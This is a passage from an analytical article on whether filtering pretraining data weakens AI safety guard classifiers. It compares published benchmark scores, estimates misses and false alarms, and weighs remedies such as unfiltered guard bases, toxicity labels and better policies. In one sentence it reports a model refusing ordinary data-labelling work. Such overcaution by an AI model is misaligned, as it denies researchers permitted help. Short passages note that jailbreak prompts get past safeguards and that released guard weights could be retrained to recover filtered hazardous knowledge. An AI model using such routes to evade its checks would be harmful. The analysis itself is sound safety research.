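| BingoGuard (8B) | Llama 3.1, pretrained only | Unsafe and adult websites | 77.9 | 75.7 |
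| BingoGuard (3.8B) | Phi-3-mini, chat | Pages of low educational level | 72.8 | 72.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | gpt-oss-20b, chat | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content | – | – |

Every guard with a filtered base model and a known score beats Llama Guard on ToxicChat, and two of the four beat it on OpenAI's dataset. But the scores come from tests run in different ways. Google reported ShieldGemma's F1 at the best possible threshold, whereas IBM used a fixed threshold and, on ToxicChat, counted attempts to trick a chatbot as harmful.

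Differences in test set-up can affect scores far more than differences between guards. When Padhi and colleagues at IBM tested the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma on OpenAI's set, its F1 was only 23.4, compared with 82.1 in Google's test. They had given it only the rule against dangerous content, so it had no instruction to flag sexual content or hate speech. Llama Guard, which they ran with its usual policy, scored 75.5, almost exactly the figure Google reported.

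### ShieldGemma and Llama Guard

Google and Meta each fine-tuned their guards on about 10,500 labelled examples, so the two seem natural to compare. ShieldGemma's average AUPRC was 0.108 higher than that of Meta's guard, a lead that *ShieldGemma* reports as 10.8%. Most of the lead came from ToxicChat, where the gap was 0.156, compared with 0.060 on OpenAI's set.

Even the smaller of those two leads is partly due to a difference in instructions. Google gave ShieldGemma OpenAI's definition of each harm, while Llama Guard was scored with only OpenAI's category names. Adding descriptions and a few examples raised Llama Guard's score by 0.025, which would cut ShieldGemma's lead on that set to 0.035.

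Much else differed between the two guards:

| | Llama Guard | ShieldGemma (9B) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the base model | 2 trillion tokens | 8 trillion tokens, with a larger model as teacher |
| Base model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 45.3% | 71.3% |
| Chat training before fine-tuning | No | Yes |
| Choice of examples | Random three quarters of 13,997 pairs | Mostly uncertain cases out of 134,000 |
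| Labels | Meta's red team | Majority of three raters |
| Length of fine-tuning | About one pass through the data | 4,000 steps of 16 inputs |
| Policy in the input | All categories at once | One rule at a time |
| Rules on harassment and profanity | No separate categories | One category for each |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each had about 10,500 training examples, but Llama Guard learned from about twice as many original labelled prompts. Meta labelled both the prompt and the response in each pair, while only half of ShieldGemma's examples, or about 5,250, were for judging prompts. Google then added copies with the identity terms swapped. ShieldGemma still did better on ToxicChat's prompts. Its examples were harder, and its rules on harassment and profanity probably suit ToxicChat better than Llama Guard's policy does.

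Any of these differences could have produced part of the lead, so the comparison can't measure the effect of the filter. If filtering had lowered ShieldGemma's score by 0.03 and everything else had raised it by 0.138, Google would have reported the same result. The comparison does show that a developer can filter a base model's data and still build a good guard from that model. This rules out the strongest version of the argument, that a guard needs an unfiltered base to work well.

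Despite the filtering, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 may have been trained on as much toxic text as Llama 2. It was trained on four times as much text overall, so the amounts would be equal if the toxic share of its data were a quarter of Llama 2's.

The base model of ShieldGemma's smallest version was pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, the same number as Llama 2, Llama Guard's base model. Its pretraining data therefore probably contained less toxic text, unless Google's sources were much worse before filtering. This version of ShieldGemma also has fewer than half as many parameters as Llama Guard, but its average AUPRC on the public tests was 0.096 higher, almost as large a lead as that of the 9-billion-parameter version. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining text can explain this lead. The remaining possible explanations are the teacher, the chat training, the choice of examples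 and the policy.

### Granite Guardian on toxic text

IBM's filter is the most relevant to toxic text, because hate speech and profanity are what it was meant to remove. If it weakened Granite Guardian, the damage should show most on tests of abusive language. These are the AUC scores that Padhi and colleagues report for Llama Guard and the 8-billion-parameter Granite Guardian:

| Test | Llama Guard | Granite Guardian |
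|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.955 | 0.940 |
| OpenAI's set | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Aegis, prompts | 0.852 | 0.924 |
| BeaverTails, responses | 0.787 | 0.895 |
| SafeRLHF, responses | 0.716 | 0.846 |
| XSTest, responses | 0.925 | 0.979 |

At first sight, these results fit the argument against filtering. Granite Guardian is well ahead on four tests but has no lead on ToxicChat and OpenAI's set, where much of the harmful text is abusive, hateful or sexual. Granite's base model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, according to IBM's *granite 3.0 8b base*, so we might have expected Granite Guardian to beat a guard based on Llama 2 on every test.

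The difference between the two guards' policies explains the pattern at least as well. Padhi and colleagues asked Granite Guardian about harm in general, while Llama Guard checked for its six categories. Aegis covers 13 kinds of risk and BeaverTails 14, including privacy violations and animal abuse, so a guard with a narrow policy will miss some of the content they label harmful. Llama Guard's policy covers most of the categories in OpenAI's set, which are sexual content, hate, violence, harassment and self-harm, and the two guards tie on that set.

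Granite Guardian's training may also have made up for some of what the filter removed. IBM had people label about 7,000 prompt-response pairs, then 1,000 more that were difficult for an early version of the guard and about 2,000 synthetic ones, and combined these with other public and synthetic data. Padhi and colleagues fine-tuned both the pretrained Granite model and the chat version. The chat version worked better, and they suggest that its safety training, which Llama Guard's starting model lacked, had already taught it to tell desirable answers from undesirable ones.

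### BingoGuard on two base models

Yin and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison, because they fine-tuned two versions of BingoGuard on the same data, one from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and the other from Phi-3-mini with 3.8 billion. The training set has 54,897 examples, made up of 35,575 prompts to classify, 16,722 responses to classify, and 2,600 examples that teach the guard to rate how severe a harmful response is.

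They also kept Llama Guard 3's base model and input format for the larger version, so by their account only the training data separates the two. The three guards together allow a comparison between the effect of changing the data and the effect of changing the base model. The averages are calculated from the F1 scores that Yin and colleagues give for each test:

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | BingoGuard, Llama 3.1 | BingoGuard, Phi-3 |
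|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 50.9 | 75.7 | 72.5 |
| OpenAI's set | 79.4 | 77.9 | 72.8 |
| Aegis | 74.8 | 90.4 | 90.0 |
| XSTest prompts | 88.3 | 94.9 | 90.8 |
| WildGuard prompts | 70.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 |
| Average of these five | 72.7 | 85.6 | 83.0 |
| Average of four response tests | 69.6 | 80.4 | 80.2 |

New training data raised the average score by 13 points on prompts and 11 on responses. Switching from Llama 3.1 to Phi-3 lowered it by 2.6 points on prompts and 0.2 on responses. On these tests, a developer has much more to gain from better training data than from a different base model.

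In the first column, Llama Guard 3 does worse on ToxicChat than the first Llama Guard, and Meta began filtering unsafe websites out of its pretraining data between the two. But Meta's fine-tuning data or policy, rather than the filtering, must account for most of Llama Guard 3's poor score, because the Llama 3.1 version of BingoGuard was fine-tuned from the same pretrained model and scored almost 25 points higher.

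The Phi-3 version of BingoGuard matches the other version on WildGuard's prompts and nearly matches it on Aegis, but it is 3.2 points behind on ToxicChat, 4.1 on XSTest and 5.1 on OpenAI's set. OpenAI's set consists of web text, including the kind of abusive and sexual material that a filter for educational level would remove. The gap there could be a small effect of Phi-3's filtering.

The gap could equally come from Phi-3-mini's size, since it has less than half as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. BingoGuard's training prompts came partly from WildGuard's training set, so the test on which the guards tie resembles their fine-tuning data. They differ on less familiar tests, and a weaker base model of any kind might show the same pattern. Phi-3-mini also had chat training, which the pretrained Llama 3.1 did not, but this probably matters little here. When Yin and colleagues started from the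 chat version of Llama 3.1 instead, the average on three response tests fell by only 0.3 points.

Their figures for the effect of the base model are also inconsistent. On those three response tests, Phi-3 is 0.6 points behind in the main results, 1.2 in a separate comparison of training choices, and 1.9 in the accompanying text. The gap is small by any of these figures, but they are too uncertain to support an estimate of how much filtering reduces performance.

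The base model mattered more when the guards had to rate severity. Yin and colleagues define four levels of harmful response. For invasion of privacy, a level 1 response discusses the subject, level 2 gives general instructions, level 3 gives detailed instructions, and level 4 gives instructions that someone could act on at once. The Llama 3.1 version averaged an F1 of 78.4 across the levels, and the Phi-3 version averaged 73.6. Llama 3.1 led by 10 points at level 3, but Phi-3 was slightly ahead at level 2. Rating an answer's severity may well take more knowledge of the subject than noticing that it is harmful, though a larger model would probably do better at this even if no pretraining data had been filtered.

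Meta filtered Llama 3.1's data too, so the comparison has no unfiltered control. To generate harmful responses for the training data, Yin and colleagues used Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral chat models that they had fine-tuned on a few hundred examples for each level of severity. The experiment therefore shows how well a heavily filtered base model, Phi-3, can do when it is fine-tuned on harmful examples from models with less selective pretraining data.

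WildGuard compares six base models fine-tuned on the same data, including Llama 2, whose pretraining data was not filtered for toxicity, and a Gemma model, whose data was. Llama 2 scored only 0.1 points above the lowest of the six on the public prompt tests, so Gemma was at most 0.1 points behind it. However, Gemma was the stronger model in general, which could hide a modest loss from filtering. Google DeepMind reports an MMLU score of 64.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma, compared with 45.3% for Llama 2 of the same size.

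### gpt-oss-safeguard and hazardous knowledge

Among these guard models, only gpt-oss-safeguard has a base model that was filtered for hazardous knowledge, and there is less evidence about it than about the others. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) compares it with Llama Guard on prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. Given a policy with Llama Guard's 14 hazard categories, gpt-oss-safeguard performed better than Llama Guard but worse than the researchers' own chat model, which they had trained to check its draft answers before giving them. Llama Guard also judged whether the attacks had succeeded, which makes the ranking less reliable.

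The result combines all kinds of harm. OpenAI filtered mainly for dangerous biology, so a guard could do well overall and still be weak on that subject. The larger gpt-oss model could have the same weakness. It did about as well as the best guards in the benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, but its score there is an average over 11 kinds of harm.

gpt-oss-safeguard can probably at least recognise a question about a dangerous pathogen, because OpenAI's filter left a great deal of science in place. With its longest reasoning, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model correctly answers 71.5% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and the larger model nearly matches OpenAI's o3 on a test of health conversations. Even a filter that removes half of a biology dataset leaves the other half for the model to learn from. A guard built on such a model should know the vocabulary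 of the field, unlike the models that Rathi and Radford trained without any medical text.

gpt-oss-safeguard can also draw on the policy in its input and reason about it before it answers. The researchers behind *CourtGuard* (2026), for example, ran it with detailed MLCommons policies and a medium amount of reasoning. If it did well on biological prompts in such a test, the policy might have supplied some of what the filter took out. An operator would be glad of that, but it would make the filter's own effect harder to see.

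OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology, as an attacker might, and found that it still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This is consistent with the premise that fine-tuning can't easily restore hazardous knowledge that was filtered out. But OpenAI didn't put an unfiltered version through the same training, so the filter may not be the reason. The threshold also concerns how much a model could help someone build a weapon, and a guard needs far less knowledge to flag a request for such help.

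## What filtering would cost a guard, and how to avoid the cost

Guards with filtered base models can do well on public tests, but the experiments with toxic text suggest that filtering still costs a little accuracy. Even a small loss can matter to an operator whose guard reads a great many messages. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a guard reads 1,000,000 prompts, that 1% of them are harmful, and that it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If filtering the base model lowered recall from 90% to 85% and changed nothing else, the results would be:

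| | Recall of 90% | Recall of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts caught | 9,000 | 8,500 |
| Harmful prompts missed | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Precision | 47.6% | 46.2% |
| F1 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Misses would rise by half, but precision would fall by only 1.4 points and F1 by about 0.02, so someone comparing the two guards by F1 might well call them equal. The operator could lower the threshold to bring recall back to 90%, but the guard would raise more false alarms. If the false positive rate doubled to 2%, the guard would flag 19,800 harmless prompts and its precision would drop to 31%.

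The harm from 500 extra misses also depends on how many of those prompts the chatbot itself refuses. If it refused nine in ten, only 50 would get a harmful answer. It would probably refuse fewer, because a disguise that gets a prompt past the guard may also get it past the chatbot.

### Why test scores can't be converted into misses

The figures above are invented because nobody can work out real ones from published scores. DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* reports one of the few direct measurements of how a toxicity filter affects a classifier. DeepMind pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept only 22% of the documents. A linear classifier reading the resulting model's activations had an F1 of 0.73 on toxic text, compared with 0.78 for a model pretrained without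 the filter.

If the imaginary guard's F1 fell by 0.05, it might either miss about 1,000 more harmful prompts with no increase in false alarms, or raise about 2,500 more false alarms without missing any more harmful prompts.

AUC is even harder to convert, because it covers every possible threshold and an operator uses only one, usually one with few false alarms. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, removing C4 documents with scores above 0.5 lowered average AUC from 88.9% to 87.3%. Those averages are consistent with very different levels of recall at a false positive rate of 1%. If the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless texts follow bell curves of the same width, recall would fall from 27% to 24%. If the curve for harmful texts is twice as wide, recall would fall from 58% to 54%.

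The tests also contain a much larger share of harmful text than ordinary traffic does. To measure how the guards would perform in use, a developer has to run both on the operator's own traffic, at the threshold the operator would use. If each guard is tested on a separate sample, reliably distinguishing 90% recall from 85% takes roughly 700 harmful prompts per guard. If 1% of prompts are harmful, people would have to label about 70,000 prompts per guard to find that many. Testing both guards on the same prompts would reduce the number needed.

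### Harmless text by and about minorities

Toxicity filters remove more harmless text for some groups than for others, so an average can hide a cost that falls on a small group of users. *What Are They Filtering Out?* used five samples of about 103,000 English web pages each. It linked the names of people on those pages to a database of gender and origin, then applied seven filters that developers have used. The table shows the share of mentions that four of the filters removed. "Post-colonial" is the paper's term, and it includes some ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

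| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of bad words, used for C4 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier, used for the Pile | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, scores of 0.8 or more | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |

The first three filters removed mentions of women much more often than mentions of men, but showed no consistent gap by origin. Part of the gender gap comes from pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. The three classifiers each removed less than 1% of mentions in every group, which would hardly leave a model short of text about women. The study counts names and doesn't train models, so it can't show how the gap affects a guard.

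In DeepMind's experiment, filtering raised the model's loss on every kind of text tested, but more on text about women than on text about men. Before filtering, the two losses were almost identical, at 3.414 for text about female actors and 3.412 for text about male ones. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on that text the most. Tweets in African American English already had a loss of 5.53, compared with 4.77 for tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and filtering widened the gap. Only about 0.07% of C4's documents are in African American English, so a model has little of it to learn from even before filtering.

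*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* reports a similar pattern in a GPT-2 model that was made less toxic after pretraining, rather than by filtering its pretraining data. With one method, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, grew by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. The researchers trace this to the methods' labelled data, because annotators who don't know African American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities.

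This gap in the base model's knowledge could cause a guard to raise false alarms. The guard's fine-tuning data contains many attacks on gay people and Muslims. Pretraining on plenty of ordinary writing by and about these groups gives a base model good evidence that "gay" and "Muslim" are usually harmless words. If a filter removes much of that writing, the labelled attacks will have more influence on how the guard treats these words, and it may flag a request for a gay-friendly church.

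The guard's overall false positive rate would barely show it. Suppose that 20,000 of the harmless prompts in the earlier example are in African American English, and that the false positive rate on them rises from 1% to 3%. The guard would wrongly flag 400 more of these prompts, but its overall rate would rise only from 1% to 1.04%.

None of these three works measures a guard's false positives. The closest evidence comes from DeepMind's researchers, who asked people to rate model-written text that Perspective had scored above 0.75. For the models with the strongest measures against toxicity, the raters considered most of this text harmless. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". These are Perspective's errors on a filtered model's writing, and a guard fine-tuned from that model might make different ones.

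A direct test would be to fine-tune two guards in the same way, one from a filtered base model and one from an unfiltered one, and compare how often each wrongly flags harmless text from each group. The GPT-2 study paired tweets in African American English with equivalents in White-Aligned English. Such pairs would suit this test well because a difference in subject could not explain a difference in a guard's classifications.

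### A separate base for the guard

A developer who filters a chatbot's pretraining data could pretrain a second, smaller model on unfiltered data and use it only for the guard. In normal use, a guard returns a label, so the chatbot's users wouldn't see any abuse it is able to write.

The extra computing could be modest. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so pretraining a guard's base with 2 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 0.4% as much as pretraining a 70-billion-parameter chatbot on 15 trillion. The small size might not hurt the guard's performance much either, since the 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma scored almost as well as the larger versions on public tests. But most companies that make guards start from someone else's pretrained model, and for them even a small pretraining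 run would be a large new expense.

Llama Guard shows that a guard built on an unfiltered base model works in practice, since an operator can put it in front of any chatbot. But such a guard would probably be only slightly more accurate than one built on a mildly filtered base.

Releasing such a guard's weights is risky because anyone who downloads them can use the guard for something other than classification. Inan and colleagues warn that Llama Guard may write unethical or unsafe text if prompted as a chat model, mainly because Meta gave it no safety training for that use. The outside testers they hired to look for such problems found no risks beyond those of the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Meta had already made that model public, so releasing Llama Guard added little risk.

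If a developer had released only filtered models, though, the guard would be the easiest place to find what the filters had removed. This hardly matters for toxic text, since people can write insults without help and many public models can write them too. But it could defeat the purpose of filtering out hazardous knowledge, because an attacker could retrain the guard instead of a filtered model.

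The developer could keep the guard's weights private and offer it as an online service, so that customers couldn't fine-tune it. The developer could also build the guard from a model that doesn't generate text, as Zaratiana and colleagues did for GLiGuard. This makes misuse harder, although it doesn't remove what the model has learned.

For many developers, the best compromise may be to leave toxic text in the guard's pretraining data but remove hazardous papers. Toxic text measurably improves recognition, though only slightly, and adds little risk. Hazardous papers add more risk, and there is weaker evidence that a guard needs them to recognise dangerous requests.

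### Continued pretraining on the removed text

A developer who has only a filtered model could copy it, continue pretraining the copy on the text the filter removed, and then fine-tune the copy into a guard. The chatbot would still use the original filtered model. If the filter removed 2% of 10 trillion tokens, a full pass through the removed text would cover 200 billion tokens, but a sample might well be enough.

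The removed text would also contain much harmless writing removed by mistake. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, asked people to check a sample of the documents their filter proposed to remove. The reviewers judged 9.4% harmful and 83.2% harmless, while another 5.9% discussed hateful views or argued against them. Continued pretraining on documents like these could therefore help a guard recognise abuse and leave harmless text alone.

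HateBERT is the nearest test of this remedy, and any advantage it had came in tests with fairly few labelled examples. Nobody had filtered BERT's original data for toxicity, so a filtered base model might benefit more. Glarou and Jaggi started from filtered models and quickly restored their ability to predict medical text, but they didn't test classification.

Ngo and colleagues tried continued training in the opposite direction. They took a 355-million-parameter model that they had pretrained on data filtered with a word list, and trained it for another 30,000 steps on more strictly filtered text. It then wrote less toxic text. Later training can evidently change what a model writes, but they did not measure whether it also changed what the model recognised.

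Continued pretraining on nothing but abuse for billions of tokens may cause a model to lose some of its general knowledge or to treat harmless messages as hostile. Mixing in ordinary text should reduce both problems. The copy's weights are also about as risky to release as those of a separate unfiltered base, so a developer would have to take the same precautions.

### Labelling toxic text instead of deleting it

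A developer can also leave toxic text in the pretraining data and mark it, so that the model learns what abuse looks like and associates it with a warning. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested this at NVIDIA in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. Unusually, they measured both how well the models detected offensive language and how much of it the models generated.

They split their training data into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. About 4.1% scored 0.5 or more. In one version, they put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of these toxic samples, and a sentence with the opposite message before 90% of the samples that scored below 0.1. About 65% of all samples had no label, so the models also learned to handle ordinary unlabelled text. A second version used a numerical toxicity score instead of a sentence. For comparison,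 they trained models on filtered data, with every toxic sample replaced by a non-toxic one.

The researchers tested detection on four tasks, such as deciding whether a text is an intentional insult. They put 32 labelled examples in the input instead of fine-tuning the models. The table shows relative changes from ordinary pretraining. The smaller models had 357 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and their figures are averages over four combinations of model size and amount of data.

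| Treatment of toxic samples | Detection (AUC), smaller models | Detection (AUC), 8.3 billion parameters | Probability of toxic output, smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence as label | +1.3% | +12.7% | −61% |
| Score as label | +1.4% | – | −54% |
| Replacement with non-toxic text | +2.5% | +11.5% | −17% |

Labels made the models much less likely to write toxic text when the prompt began with the non-toxic label. They also improved detection, but not clearly more than filtering did. Filtering did better in the smaller models and slightly worse in the largest.

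Filtering improved detection, which is surprising because Longpre and colleagues found the opposite. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on non-toxic text assigns low probability to toxic sentences, which could help it distinguish them from non-toxic ones. Rathi and Radford offer much the same explanation for their medical filters.

But another result in the same work suggests the opposite. When the researchers removed whole documents with scores above 0.5 and didn't replace them, detection in a 357-million-parameter model fell by 8%. They had removed only 2.5% of the documents, so a shortage of text is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Small models that learn a task from 32 examples can give erratic answers, so a good part of these differences may be noise. The experiment shows that labelling can make a model less toxic without any measured loss of detection,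 but it doesn't show that labelling produces a better base for a guard than filtering does.

The good and bad tags that Korbak and colleagues used work in a similar way. The researchers suspected that a model trained only on tagged sentences would do worse on untagged ones, and that leaving some sentences untagged would help. This matters for a guard because users' messages arrive without tags. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) adds that the model must not write the tags itself, so the developer sets their probability to zero during generation.

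Maini and colleagues instead inserted a marker into harmful passages during pretraining. When the finished model writes, their method compares possible continuations and prefers those after which the marker is least likely to appear. The marker's probability serves as a built-in harm score, and a developer could test whether it also works on users' messages. Their results concern the safety and general ability of the model's own answers. The model also refused somewhat more harmless requests, so a guard built from it might raise more false alarms.

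Labels seem to work best when they are used from the beginning of pretraining. When Korbak and colleagues introduced their tags to a finished model, its safety and general ability got worse over the first 100 million tokens. Maini and colleagues found that when a model learned to link harmful text with a marker only during fine-tuning, it lost the link after further fine-tuning on harmless text. A company that builds guards from somebody else's model therefore can't easily add labels afterwards.

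A label may also explain what is wrong with a text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) prepared a collection of old books and newspapers for pretraining, many from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They had Llama 3.1 write a content warning for each mildly toxic passage, giving legal, moral or cultural reasons, and rewrite the worst passages. Training on passages with these warnings could show a base model both abusive wording and why it is abusive, which is close to what a guard needs. They tested the classifier that sorts the passages, but did not test a language model trained on the result.

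Labels inherit the errors of the classifier that assigns them. If Perspective marks a harmless passage in African American English as toxic, the model still trains on the passage, which is better than deletion, but it also learns to connect the dialect with toxicity. Labelling is also less suitable for hazardous knowledge, because a model trained on a paper about making a poison can learn the method despite a warning label. And anyone with the weights can get toxic text by prompting the model with the toxic label, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge.

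### More and better fine-tuning data

Labelled examples are the most familiar remedy, and the developer can use them regardless of what was in the base model's pretraining data. They also have the strongest record of improving guards, as the BingoGuard comparison showed.

The right examples are hard to find. If 1% of an operator's prompts are harmful, people have to read about 500,000 random prompts to find 5,000 harmful ones. Checking only the prompts that the guard flags takes far less reading, because nearly half of them are harmful in the earlier example. But the flagged prompts include none of the 1,500 harmful ones that the guard missed, which are the most useful for training it. A developer can find some of these by running a second guard, preferably one with an unfiltered base, and asking people to label the prompts on which the two disagree. This would also turn up harmless prompts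 that only the filtered guard flags, including any that it flags because of a dialect or an identity word.

Another way to save labour is to have a large model label the examples. Arnett and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to rate 2 million passages for violence and four kinds of prejudice, each on a scale from 0 to 3. They then fine-tuned a small DeBERTa model on about 640,000 of them. Its ratings matched Llama 3.1's on roughly 70% to 75% of passages, under a measure that keeps the many harmless passages from dominating the score. It ran about 40 times as fast.

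This approach spares people from reading hundreds of thousands of abusive passages, which was one reason the researchers chose it. But the small model also learns the large model's mistakes. Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any description of violence, and the researchers had only 15 human-labeled passages to check it against.

More labels may not fully close the gap, since Longpre and colleagues' filtered models still performed worse even after long fine-tuning. For disguised abuse, a developer would probably need new examples regularly, because people change how they disguise it when the old ways stop working.

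### A fuller policy

Writing a better policy is the easiest remedy to try, and it takes effect immediately. Inan and colleagues improved Llama Guard's score by adding descriptions and two to four examples for each category to its input. They chose safe examples that were easy to mistake for unsafe ones, so the examples also showed where each rule stops applying.

Llama Guard has an unfiltered base, but the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues suggests that a guard with a filtered base could use such additions too. The guard would still have to apply them to each message. For example, if a policy explains that a forum uses "penguins" as an insult, the guard has to judge whether a message uses the word that way or to mean the birds.

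The policy's length is also a constraint. Adding 2,000 tokens to it means processing 2 billion more tokens over a million prompts, although software can reuse stored results for the fixed part of the input. A policy is therefore better for filling particular gaps, especially recent ones, than for replacing the broad vocabulary a model learns from the web.

### Filters that depend on exposed models

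All these remedies require a developer to first separate harmful text from the rest. The filter that does this is itself a harm classifier, and developers often build it from a model whose training data included harmful text.

Ngo and colleagues' method makes the dependence plain. They first pretrained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. They then wrote short "trigger phrases" that sum up racist or nationalist propaganda, and measured how likely the model thought each phrase was to follow the opening of a document:

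score(d) = max over t of log p(t | d)

Here d is the opening of the document and t is a trigger phrase. If a racist slogan would be a natural next sentence, the document probably expresses similar views. The researchers first removed some documents with a word list, then removed those that scored above −4. Together, these steps made the collection 3.7% smaller.

The method relies on what the model learned from unfiltered text about which documents such slogans tend to follow. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters didn't reliably find the right documents. Ngo and colleagues concluded that the filter needs a larger model, and they list its dependence on unfiltered pretraining as a limitation.

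Newer filters rely less directly on models that have seen harmful text. Maini and colleagues used a GPT-4 model to label 10,000 examples for a small classifier, and also had a Qwen 2.5 model score the pretraining data. Arnett and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 as labellers before choosing Llama 3.1. Claude was the most likely to refuse, so safety training can interfere with labelling even when a model could probably recognise the harm. The researchers report that Llama 3.1 labelled the data well, although Meta had filtered many unsafe websites out of its pretraining data. Building a filter may therefore require a model that has seen some harmful text, but not necessarily one trained on unfiltered data.

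Filtering thus moves some of the exposure to another model instead of ending it. This can still be worthwhile, because a company can keep one exposed model on its own computers and use it to filter the training data for many models that it releases. The public would then have access only to the models trained on filtered data, and an attacker would have to steal the exposed model to misuse it.

The exposed model could also help to build the guard. A developer with its own good filter already has a model that recognises harmful text, and could fine-tune the guard from it or use it to label the guard's training data. The main obstacle is that a filter classifies web pages, while a guard classifies conversations. This seems manageable, since HarmFormer, which Mendu and colleagues trained on web pages, did slightly better than Llama Guard 3 on OpenAI's moderation set. A guard's developers might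 therefore have to pretrain a separate unfiltered base only if the filter came from outside the company or was too crude, such as a word list.

Filters also miss some harmful text, which stays in the pretraining data. Ngo and colleagues' reviewers found harmful text in 0.66% of the documents that the filter marked to keep. If the filter had removed the highest-scoring 10% of documents, about two fifths of the harmful ones would have remained. A guard's base model would still have been trained on a good deal of hateful text, though mostly of the kinds that the filter was worst at finding.

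A model exposed to harmful text in pretraining also goes out of date. Ngo and colleagues point out that a filter built on an old model can miss hateful text about recent events, and a guard that learned from the same model would tend to miss it too. Developers who filter the pretraining data of every new model would still need somebody to keep training a model on current abuse, or to keep supplying human labels for it.
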